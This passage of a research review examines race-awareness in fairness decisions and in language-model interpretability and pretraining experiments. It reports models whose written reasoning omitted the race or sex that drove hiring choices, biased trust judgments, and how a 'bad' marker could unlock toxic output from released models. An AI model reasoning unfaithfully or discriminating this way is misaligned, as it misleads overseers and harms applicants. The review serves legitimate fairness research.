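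Doctors at the hospital made the final enrolment decisions for many patients. They could see the patients and consider far more than the score, but they did little to correct it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%, which suggests that measuring need better would have helped much more in this hospital than relying on doctors' discretion.

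### Hiring without the criminal record or the name

Employers can also guess at what an application leaves out. "Ban the box" laws stop them from asking about criminal history on application forms. Supporters often present these laws as a way to help Black men, who disproportionately have criminal records. But the form usually still shows the applicant's name, so an employer may infer race from the name and use it to guess whether the applicant has a record.

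Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. The applicants were fictitious young men with distinctively Black or white names, and some had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call an applicant who had none, so the laws addressed a real obstacle.

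At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr think the most likely explanation is that employers overestimate how much conviction rates differ by race. Some Black applicants without records therefore lost the chance to show that they had none.

The experiment measured callbacks to fictitious young male applicants, so it could not show who would be hired. Evidence on employment is more mixed. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that the economist Jennifer Doleac found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees after these laws, while Shoag and Veuger found benefits for low-skilled African American workers and probable harm to women. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do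 ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* notes that the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, published a critique of the unfavourable studies. In their policy brief *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr conclude only that the measure is counterproductive for reducing racial disparity "at least taken alone". They suggest governments might combine it with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records.

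France tried hiding applicants' identities. A 2006 law required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous applications, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency began a voluntary trial. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates the trial and defines minority candidates as people who were born abroad, have immigrant parents or live in deprived neighbourhoods.

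The trial ran for ten months in eight of France's roughly one hundred departments. J-PAL, the research network to which the three economists belong, reports in its summary *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* that 62% of the firms invited agreed to take part. Agency staff selected suitable candidates for each vacancy. A random draw then determined whether the firm received ordinary résumés or ones without the name, sex, age, address and marital status. The sample consisted of 598 vacancies matched to 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anonymes, en France*.

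With anonymous résumés, minority candidates' interview rate was about 13 percentage points below that of other candidates, compared with 2.4 points with ordinary résumés. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Minority candidates in the sample more often had interruptions in their work history. Further analysis suggested that the participating firms tended to overlook these interruptions when they could see the candidate's name and address, which the anonymous résumés left out.

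Because the draw was random, the trial gives good evidence about what anonymity did at these firms. But the firms had volunteered, and they tended to be already more willing to hire minority candidates. Anonymity kept them from acting on that willingness. It might prevent discrimination at a hostile firm, but this trial can't show how often. The government nevertheless abandoned the policy in 2015, citing the results along with the costs and difficulty of implementing it.

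The best-known example in favour of concealment comes from music. Starting in the 1970s, many US orchestras held auditions behind a screen so that the jury could not see who was playing. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compared how the same musicians fared with and without a screen, and concluded that screens helped women to advance and win jobs.

Goldin and Rouse's statistics remain in dispute. In the simple averages, women did worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse argued that the pool of women differed between the two kinds of audition, so they compared the same musician's results in both. That left them with fewer useful cases and some very imprecise estimates, and in semi-final rounds the screen appeared to hurt women. They acknowledged both problems in the paper. In 2019 critics, including the statistician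 Andrew Gelman, argued that the data were too noisy to support the large effects that later accounts often quoted. The study is consistent with a real benefit but does not establish its size.

Concealment should still work better in an audition than on a résumé, because the jury hears the performance it has to judge and doesn't need to know the player's sex to interpret it. Few proxies for sex get past the screen, and some orchestras laid carpet to muffle the sound of women's shoes. An employment gap on a résumé, by contrast, may mean different things depending on who the applicant is.

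### Race in medical formulas

Institutions in kidney medicine used race and then decided to stop. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle. Many US laboratories used an equation, published in 2009, that raised the estimate for any patient recorded as Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their data tended to have more creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

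A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's referral to a specialist or placement on the transplant waiting list. Critics also objected to treating a social category as a biological measurement and to applying one correction to everyone in it. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

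Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, found that deleting the race term from the old equation made it underestimate Black patients' kidney function. The new equation, which they fitted without race, reduced that error but somewhat overestimated function in other patients. Adding cystatin C, a second substance measured in the blood, improved accuracy and narrowed the difference between the groups. As with the hospital algorithm, much of the improvement came from better measurement, and the researchers needed participants' race to check whether the change had worked.

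Removing race from some medical predictions can disadvantage Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. Doctors ask about family history because it helps predict the disease, but records of it may be less reliable for Black patients. In data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, a large US health study, reported family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants.

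In an invented example, 20 of every 100 people in each group have a parent who had the disease. These 20 have an 8% risk, and the other 80 have a 4% risk. The records include every affected parent of a White patient but only half of those of Black patients. White patients with no recorded family history therefore have a 4% risk. Of every 100 Black patients, 90 have no recorded family history, but 10 of those 90 do have an affected parent, so the average risk among the 90 is about 4.4%. A model that cannot use race has to give Black and White patients with no recorded family history the same estimate, which will be too low for the Black patients.

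Zink and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. The adjustment compensates for poor records and doesn't rely on a biological difference. It also moves patients towards care, whereas the kidney adjustment could keep them from it. More complete family histories would presumably be a better remedy, but a clinic may have to use the records it has.

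### What the law permits

US law restricts using race in a decision more than using it in an audit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment statute, prohibits disparate treatment, and since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cut-offs by race or sex. That would generally rule out Lamba and colleagues' most successful method for an employment test. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina made such methods legally riskier elsewhere. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* cites federal credit rules under which lenders are expected to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, although mortgage lenders have to record it for monitoring. The federal government has also pulled back from using disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral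 rule may be unlawful because of its unequal effects. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on it as far as possible, and in December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal the doctrine's basis in Title VII, but weaker enforcement gives companies less reason to look for such effects.

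The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also restricts data on racial or ethnic origin. As an exception, the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not suffice and they meet conditions on security, access and deletion. The 2026 amendments grew out of a November 2025 European Commission proposal to extend this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

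The studies give a stronger case for awareness in auditing than at the moment of decision. Researchers used records of race to find the fault in the hospital algorithm and to check the new kidney equations, and neither repair required race as an input. There is also evidence for using the attribute in the decision, but it depends more on the setting. Separate thresholds worked in four programmes that offered help, and French employers who knew a candidate's background appear to have used it to excuse a gap in employment. In New Jersey and New York, however, employers who could guess an applicant's race seem to have used it to assume a criminal record. An audit leaves less room for that kind of misuse, but it only helps if someone acts on the findings.

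## Experiments on whether a network must represent race to treat it fairly

The field studies compared people and institutions that knew someone's race with others that did not. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the activations to see whether the network represents race while it computes an answer, then strengthen or weaken that representation and measure how the output changes. Such experiments bear on the fourth step of the argument, that a model able to recognise something harmful is better placed to reject it. The results are mixed: bias fell in one set of experiments when researchers made a model more aware of race, and in another when they neutralised race inside the model.

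### Why language models can't be kept unaware

A bank can remove race from its records by deleting a column, but language models learn from text, which isn't divided into columns. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes fairness through unawareness impossible for such models. One example is a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

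Less explicit signals are harder to find and remove. Anthis and colleagues note that people in groups of lower social status tend to use more first-person pronouns, that Spanish and German nouns have gender, and that dialect can reveal an author's background. They also cite research in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed Reddit users' personal characteristics from their profiles.

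Their argument rules out complete removal from the training data. Anonymising the résumés a model evaluates doesn't reliably hide race and sex either, because a language model can usually infer them from other details. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on artificial résumés set in Singapore. The languages a candidate listed helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. Résumés with cues associated with Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues associated with Malay or Indian women. How a model represents race and sex, and how that affects its answer, therefore matters more than whether the résumé states them.

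### Image networks that learned to tell the groups apart

An older result from image recognition shows that a fairness requirement can cause a network to represent group membership. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict a label, such as whether a person was smiling, from a photograph of the person's face. During training they added a penalty that grew with the gap between two groups' average scores, such as men's and women's. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the person's group from the network's last layer of activations.

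They repeated this for 72 pairings of a label with a protected attribute, with twelve penalty strengths for each. In 71 pairings the group became easier to read from the activations as the penalty grew, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. With attractiveness as the label and sex as the protected attribute, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%.

The likely reason is that a network can close a gap between groups most cheaply by raising one group's scores and lowering the other's, and to do that it has to tell them apart. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does this openly. It has one output, f(x), for the label and another, g(x), for the group, and they combine the two:

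F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

If g is close to 1 for men and 0 for women, the middle term shifts every man's score by about a₁, which has the same effect as a separate threshold for men. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same activations, so their combination is also a weighted sum of those activations. The finished network therefore has the same structure as one that never had an output for sex.

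On certain tasks this network made nearly the same decisions as the networks trained with the penalty. Lohaus and colleagues could also identify people who would have received a favourable decision from a penalised network if they had appeared to belong to the other group. This is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy because it concerns the decisions themselves. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such methods are likely to count as unlawful disparate treatment in many US settings.

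The 72 pairings covered sex, youth and visible features such as eyeglasses, but not race. Lohaus and colleagues expect different behaviour from methods that remove the attribute from the activations, though those methods typically reduce accuracy more.

### "Black" as a colour and as a race

Developers rely on post-training, often called alignment, to stop language models from endorsing racist statements. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) examined how this affects a model's representation of race. The study compared base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 models, using 9,232 prompts adapted from psychological tests of stereotyping.

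The prompts came in matched pairs. One explicit prompt asked the model how much it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and the implicit version asked the model to match the words itself. Other pairs used pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence. An unbiased model would not agree with any of the explicit stereotypes, and on the implicit prompts it would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time, the rate expected by chance.

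| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Unbiased value | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. However, when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's implicit score fell from above 50% to 38.5%. When they stated that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. The aligned model seemed to treat "black" as a colour unless the prompt clearly referred to race.

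To check this, they used activation patching. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through a stack of layers, which adjust the numbers based on the surrounding words. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one text and copy the activations for one word at one layer. They then run the model on a second text, replace the activations at a chosen position with the copied ones, and see how the output changes. The change indicates what information the copied activations carry.

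Sun and colleagues copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and pasted them over a blank in a question that asked whether the blank referred to race or colour. Their score is the increase in the probability of answering "color" minus the increase for "race", averaged over the layers. A positive score means that the activations represent colour more than race.

They ran this test on the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. The aligned version scored 0.188 on the ordinary prompts, 0.189 when the prompt said the words were colours, and −0.345 with names. The base version scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, which is close to an even balance. The aligned model could represent race, but mostly did not when the wording was ambiguous.

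If the missing representation caused the bias, supplying it should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. The aligned 8B model's implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The insertion worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question received an answer about race. This reduced implicit bias to about 42% and explicit bias from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained. But after they trained every layer, the model failed to choose an answer 16.8% of the time on a separate test of bias, compared with 0.7% before. When they trained only the early layers, it failed 3.7% of the time.

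Sun and colleagues suggest an explanation for the results: a model activates the safeguards it learned in post-training when it recognises race, but not when it represents a colour. This is an inference, because they changed the representation and measured the answers but did not locate a safeguard inside the network or observe one activating. The 8B model's safeguards were also rather weak, since it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model.

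The insertion left much of the bias in place, since 71.2% is still well above 50%. Fine-tuning reduced it more, but the training examples taught more than the meaning of two words. In one of these examples, the answer was that Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of "corporate bias". A model trained on such answers might avoid linking Black people with anything negative, regardless of how it represents an ambiguous word.

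The experiment also depends on one word pair. Revolvers are often black, and many English expressions use black to mean something bad, so some of these pairings may have nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging whether an output might offend, but it is less suited to showing that alignment strengthened a stereotype about Black people, particularly since the bias disappeared when the prompts used names.

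No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reports the nearest later result. Letting a model reason before it answers reduced implicit bias across fifteen stereotype topics, though only in some classes of model. Associations unrelated to social groups did not weaken in the same way. This would fit with the model noticing the social content and correcting for it, but a change in the answers can't establish what the model represented.

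### When the safeguard itself does harm

Even if recognising race activates a safeguard, the safeguard may not treat people fairly. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a guessing game. A model must infer which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour, truthfully 80% of the time, a figure the model isn't given. The model then estimates the participant's reliability. An estimate of 0.5 means the model treats the report as uninformative and ignores it.

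The researchers varied only the description of the participant. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, showed the widest gap when set to reason at length, ignoring 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Among those it assessed, it rated Black participants slightly more reliable, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Averaged over all sessions, Black participants received a reliability of 0.69 and white participants 0.78. An audit that excluded the ignored cases would have made the model appear to favour Black participants.

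Several other models showed no such gap. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a participant, and a larger OpenAI model ignored white participants somewhat more often than Black ones. The problem therefore depends on how developers trained the model.

When Arnold and colleagues tried to correct Luna by telling it to treat the description as irrelevant, it ignored between 63% and 93% of participants in every group, including those with no description. They had more success with feedback, scoring each model's stated reliability over twelve rounds and showing it whether each report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations they tested.

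The models' explanations also depended heavily on vocabulary. In English, the models mentioned identity in 65% of the cases where they ignored a participant described as "Black". In Spanish, they mentioned it in 70% of such cases for *afrodescendiente* but never for *negro*. Sun and colleagues found something similar with an ambiguous English word. In both experiments, the model's response to race depended partly on the word used for it, which is a weakness in any safeguard that relies on the model recognizing race.

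### Questions whose answers depend on the group

In the word tests and the urn game, a person's race should make no difference to the answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* tests models on questions where group membership should sometimes matter. It contains eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

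Four benchmarks are descriptive, and their answers rest on facts about religion, employment, US law or asylum. One legal question concerns a clothing shop that bans headwear for employees. The shop may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but by law it must make reasonable allowance for a hijab. The other four benchmarks are normative and depend on stated values. Their questions include which of two assumptions about people would do more harm, and who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party.

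The paper uses two measures. DiffAware is how often the model picks the right group on questions that require a distinction between groups. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75.

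A model that always said the groups were equal would score 0 on DiffAware, yet it could do very well on most earlier fairness tests. Of the 37 earlier benchmarks the researchers reviewed, 32 counted any difference between groups as a fault. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, two of the ten models tested, had nearly perfect scores on two popular benchmarks of that kind but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

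The researchers then tested four instructions that developers use to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The exception was the asylum benchmark, where the researchers suspect that the instruction made models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups. DiffAware fell most on the normative questions, but some factual answers also changed. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after the instruction, say that neither sex was.

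Part of this result comes from models following instructions, since one instruction said that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. The experiment shows that defining fairness as identical treatment can lead a model to miss distinctions it should draw, but not that attempts to reduce bias generally backfire. Instructions that encouraged distinctions had the opposite problem, since they raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. Some of the normative answers are also disputable. One benchmark counts it as correct to favour greater efforts to recruit underrepresented groups, which opponents of affirmative action would reject.

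In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognize when group differences matter but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. They asked ten models, including several from 2026, to decide whether group differences were relevant before answering. On the four normative benchmarks, this gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In seven smaller models, they also identified neurons (individual units inside the network) that became more active when the model was told in the prompt that differences mattered. Switching these neurons off reduced DiffAware by an average of 17%, much more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

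The neurons are evidence that the models represent something relevant to the distinction. The improvement in scores is harder to interpret. In the first step, the models often gave the same verdict on nearly every question, although each verdict was correct for half the questions. Llama 3 8B labeled differences relevant in 99% to 100% of cases on all four benchmarks. A model that has just output that verdict will probably single out a group more often, which can raise DiffAware even if the model has not understood the question. On two of the benchmarks, models answered about as well when given the wrong verdict as when given the right one.

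### Neutralising race and sex in hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the need for awareness. Karvonen and Marks asked language models to screen job applicants, using résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex. The models showed almost no bias when given simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

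These gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal them. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

Later audits agree on the direction of the bias but find smaller gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by at most 3.0 points. The prompts named the firm, job and location but did not describe the company's culture, which may partly explain the smaller gaps.

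Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by editing activations. At each layer, they averaged a model's activations over prompts about white people and over prompts about Black people, then took the difference. This gives a direction, a particular combination of the model's internal numbers along which the two groups differ. They did the same for sex. When the model later screened a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the groups:

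v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. Suppose white applicants average 6 on the race direction and Black applicants average 2. The midpoint is then 4, so the edit sets every applicant's value to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every word in every layer.

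In the four openly available models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. They had found the directions using simple artificial prompts, but the edit also worked on real résumés, and it reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan cut bias by only about half and did not generalize well to differently worded prompts.

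The method resembles Pope and Sydnor's repair of the lending model, but uses the midpoint instead of the population average. Like the bank, Karvonen and Marks needed examples labelled by group, first to find the directions and then to check the results. They were therefore aware of race when they repaired the model, even though the repair prevented race from affecting the decision.

### What could reconcile the results

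Sun and colleagues inserted activations from a phrase about race, which added the information that race was the topic. Karvonen and Marks instead removed information about which race an applicant belonged to. A model could represent that race is at issue without representing a particular applicant's race, much as an employer can know discrimination law while reading an anonymous application. Karvonen and Marks say their edit does not necessarily erase the underlying concepts, so the model may keep the kind of awareness that helped in the word tests.

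The choice of layers may matter too. Sun and colleagues got their best results in early layers, where a network plausibly settles what an ambiguous word means, but race seems to affect hiring decisions in later layers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten base models with their aligned versions, using applications that explicitly stated race, sex and disability. In Olmo 3 32B, an openly documented model, alignment barely changed how these attributes affected the decision in early layers. In deeper layers, it shifted the effects of race and sex in favour of Black and female candidates, and the effect of disability against disabled candidates. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer at once, so their experiment can't show which layers were responsible for the edit's effect.

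Wang and colleagues also found that alignment increased the advantage of Black and female candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage of disabled candidates, which shows that it does not generally make models blind to race. The original effects were very small, since the base models hardly responded even to qualifications. Still, alignment seems to have made race more influential when the application stated it, while in Sun and colleagues' tests it made race less visible when the wording was ambiguous.

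The effect of the edit depends mostly on the task. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the two résumés were equally good, so the right decision was the same for both applicants and the model lost nothing useful when it could not tell them apart. On a question about which group an insult would harm more, or which headwear an employer must allow, the edit would remove information that the answer depends on. Nobody in these studies applied the edit to questions of that kind. Measuring DiffAware after the edit would be a good test of this explanation, and an unchanged score would cast serious doubt on it.

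The closest parallel to harmful moral perspectives is questions whose answers depend on the group. A model needs to represent what supremacists believe to judge whether an essay is supremacist, so removing that knowledge would presumably make it a worse judge. Developers might instead leave the knowledge in place and stop it from influencing the model's own decisions, so that the model can represent the view without adopting it. Karvonen and Marks's results give some reason to think this is possible, but their method does not transfer directly. The midpoint between two racial groups is a sensible target because applicants of both races deserve the same treatment, but a model should not be halfway between supremacism and its rejection. Researchers who steer models away from toxic text or unwanted personas instead push the activations towards one end.

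## Pretraining experiments that remove, keep or label harmful text

Steering changes how a trained model uses what it already knows. Developers can also act earlier, when they decide whether to remove harmful documents from the training data, label them or leave them as they are. Several research groups have pretrained similar models on different versions of the same text and compared the results, which helps test the fourth step of the argument.

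### What toxicity filters cost

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To test filtering, they scored documents with Perspective, a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. They deleted every document above a chosen score and pretrained a model on the rest. Then they measured how often the model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning it on labelled examples, how well it identified toxic text written by others. The results below are for C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

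| Documents removed from C4 | Data remaining | Change in toxic output | Change in ability to identify toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

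The strictest filter cut toxic output by half, which fits the case for leaving harmful text out. It also made the model worse at recognising toxicity, though by a much smaller proportion. Most of that loss came from the hardest examples. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them implicitly hostile, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, a set of adversarial examples, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

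The loss of almost 40% of its training text can't fully explain why this model got worse at detection, though it may have contributed, since the model also answered general questions less well. When Longpre and colleagues filtered for writing quality instead, detection improved even after they removed more than half of the text. The model trained without the least toxic documents did best on every detection test.

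The original version of C4 used a cruder filter, which deleted any page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it assigned to White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups of mainly sexual pages. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a small sample of these deleted pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

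Filtering with a word list uses vocabulary as a proxy for hatefulness. Vocabulary also correlates with dialect and subject, so a filter meant to keep prejudice out of the data removed text by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly for these groups, but did not train any models to check.

### Why coded language is hard to detect from outside

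Dodge and colleagues also point out that people can express hatred without using any word on such a list, and that the same word can be more or less offensive depending on who says it. Neo-Nazis, for example, use the number 88 as code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Most other people use the number innocently, such as when they mention the keys on a piano or the year somebody was born.

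A moderator has to know the coded meaning of 88 to catch the signal, but flagging every use would wrongly accuse many people who were born in 1988. To judge a particular post, the moderator needs to model a neo-Nazi's perspective, which means knowing what such a person would want to hint at, to whom, and what else they would probably write. This should also help with codes too new to be on any list, since someone who knows which groups a movement blames, and for what, has a chance of guessing whom a new nickname refers to.

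Filtering training data by toxicity could make it harder for a model to learn what coded language means. The filter will often keep a coded post because it scores as harmless, but remove the explicit posts that reveal what the code refers to. The model would then learn the phrase without its hidden meaning, much as the aligned Llama model read "black" as a colour when the wording was ambiguous. It might also repeat the phrase without recognising that meaning.

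However, a model could learn these codes without reading a single neo-Nazi forum, because historians, journalists and anti-racist organisations explain them in plain language. This works only if the filter keeps those explanations, and word-list filters tend to remove them because people who explain slogans and slurs usually quote them. Still, the need to detect coded language is a stronger reason to keep knowledge about a harmful perspective than to keep text written by its supporters. Longpre and colleagues' filter didn't separate explanations from supporters' text, so their results can't show which kind a model needs.

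### Labelled training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to keep the knowledge while discouraging the behaviour. Their most successful method, conditional training, labels the training data. A classifier scores every sentence, and the program puts a "good" marker before each sentence with an acceptable score and a "bad" marker before each of the others. The model then trains in the ordinary way, predicting each piece of text from everything before it, including the markers. After training, the developer starts every text with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the sort of writing that followed that marker in training.

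Suppose 100 sentences in the training data begin "The new neighbours are", and 10 of them go on to insult the neighbours' race. An ordinary model learns to continue with an insult about 10% of the time. If a filter removes those 10 sentences, the model will rarely produce the insult, but it also learns less about what such insults look like. If each sentence is instead preceded by a "good" or "bad" marker, the model learns that insults almost never follow "good" and nearly always follow "bad". To do this, it has to learn what separates the insults from the other 90 sentences.

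Korbak and colleagues' method uses the label in training and then holds it fixed at "good". Pope and Sydnor's repair of the lending model works the same way, except that it fixes the label at an average.

Their models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. Samples from the ordinary model averaged 0.0141, and those from the model with labelled training averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering also reduced toxicity, but of the five methods they compared, labelled training gave the least toxic output. It also stayed closest to the output of GPT-3, a much larger model they used as the benchmark for general ability.

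Korbak and colleagues found that models given labels only after 50% or 90% of their training wrote more toxic text than a model given labels from the start. In an online summary of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they suggest that learning good behaviour may be easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but acknowledge that they lack strong evidence. They also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. After ten rounds, the model trained with labels was still less toxic than the model trained without labels had been after one.

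Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), lists two comparisons in which labelled training did not do best. A method that directly lowers the probability of bad sentences held up better against prompts designed to provoke toxicity, and filtering gave better results on a programming test. The thesis also mentions later work that got good results on toxicity after labelling only a fraction of the data.

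Korbak and colleagues claim that the model still learns from the text it avoids imitating, which is the important claim for the argument about awareness. They show that models trained with labels did about as well as ordinary ones on GLUE, a set of language comprehension tests. This evidence is indirect because GLUE contains no test of hate speech. The method also leaves the model able to write the bad text, and anyone who can insert the "bad" marker could presumably make it do so. A company can block the marker while it runs the model itself, but not after releasing the model for download.

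### Training on 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether exposure to toxic text can make a model safer. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters, on clean text from C4 and toxic text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

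Their hypothesis concerns what they call entanglement. A network represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other concepts j

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

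If three concepts share a flat plane and their directions spread out evenly, neighbouring lines are 60 degrees apart and each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity is rare in the training data, the network might place it only 20 degrees from, say, medical vocabulary, which raises the entanglement to 0.94. Moving the activations 5 units away from toxicity then makes the model more polite, but it also moves them 4.7 units along the medical direction, which makes the model worse at discussing medicine. Under the even arrangement, the shift along the medical direction would be 2.5 units.

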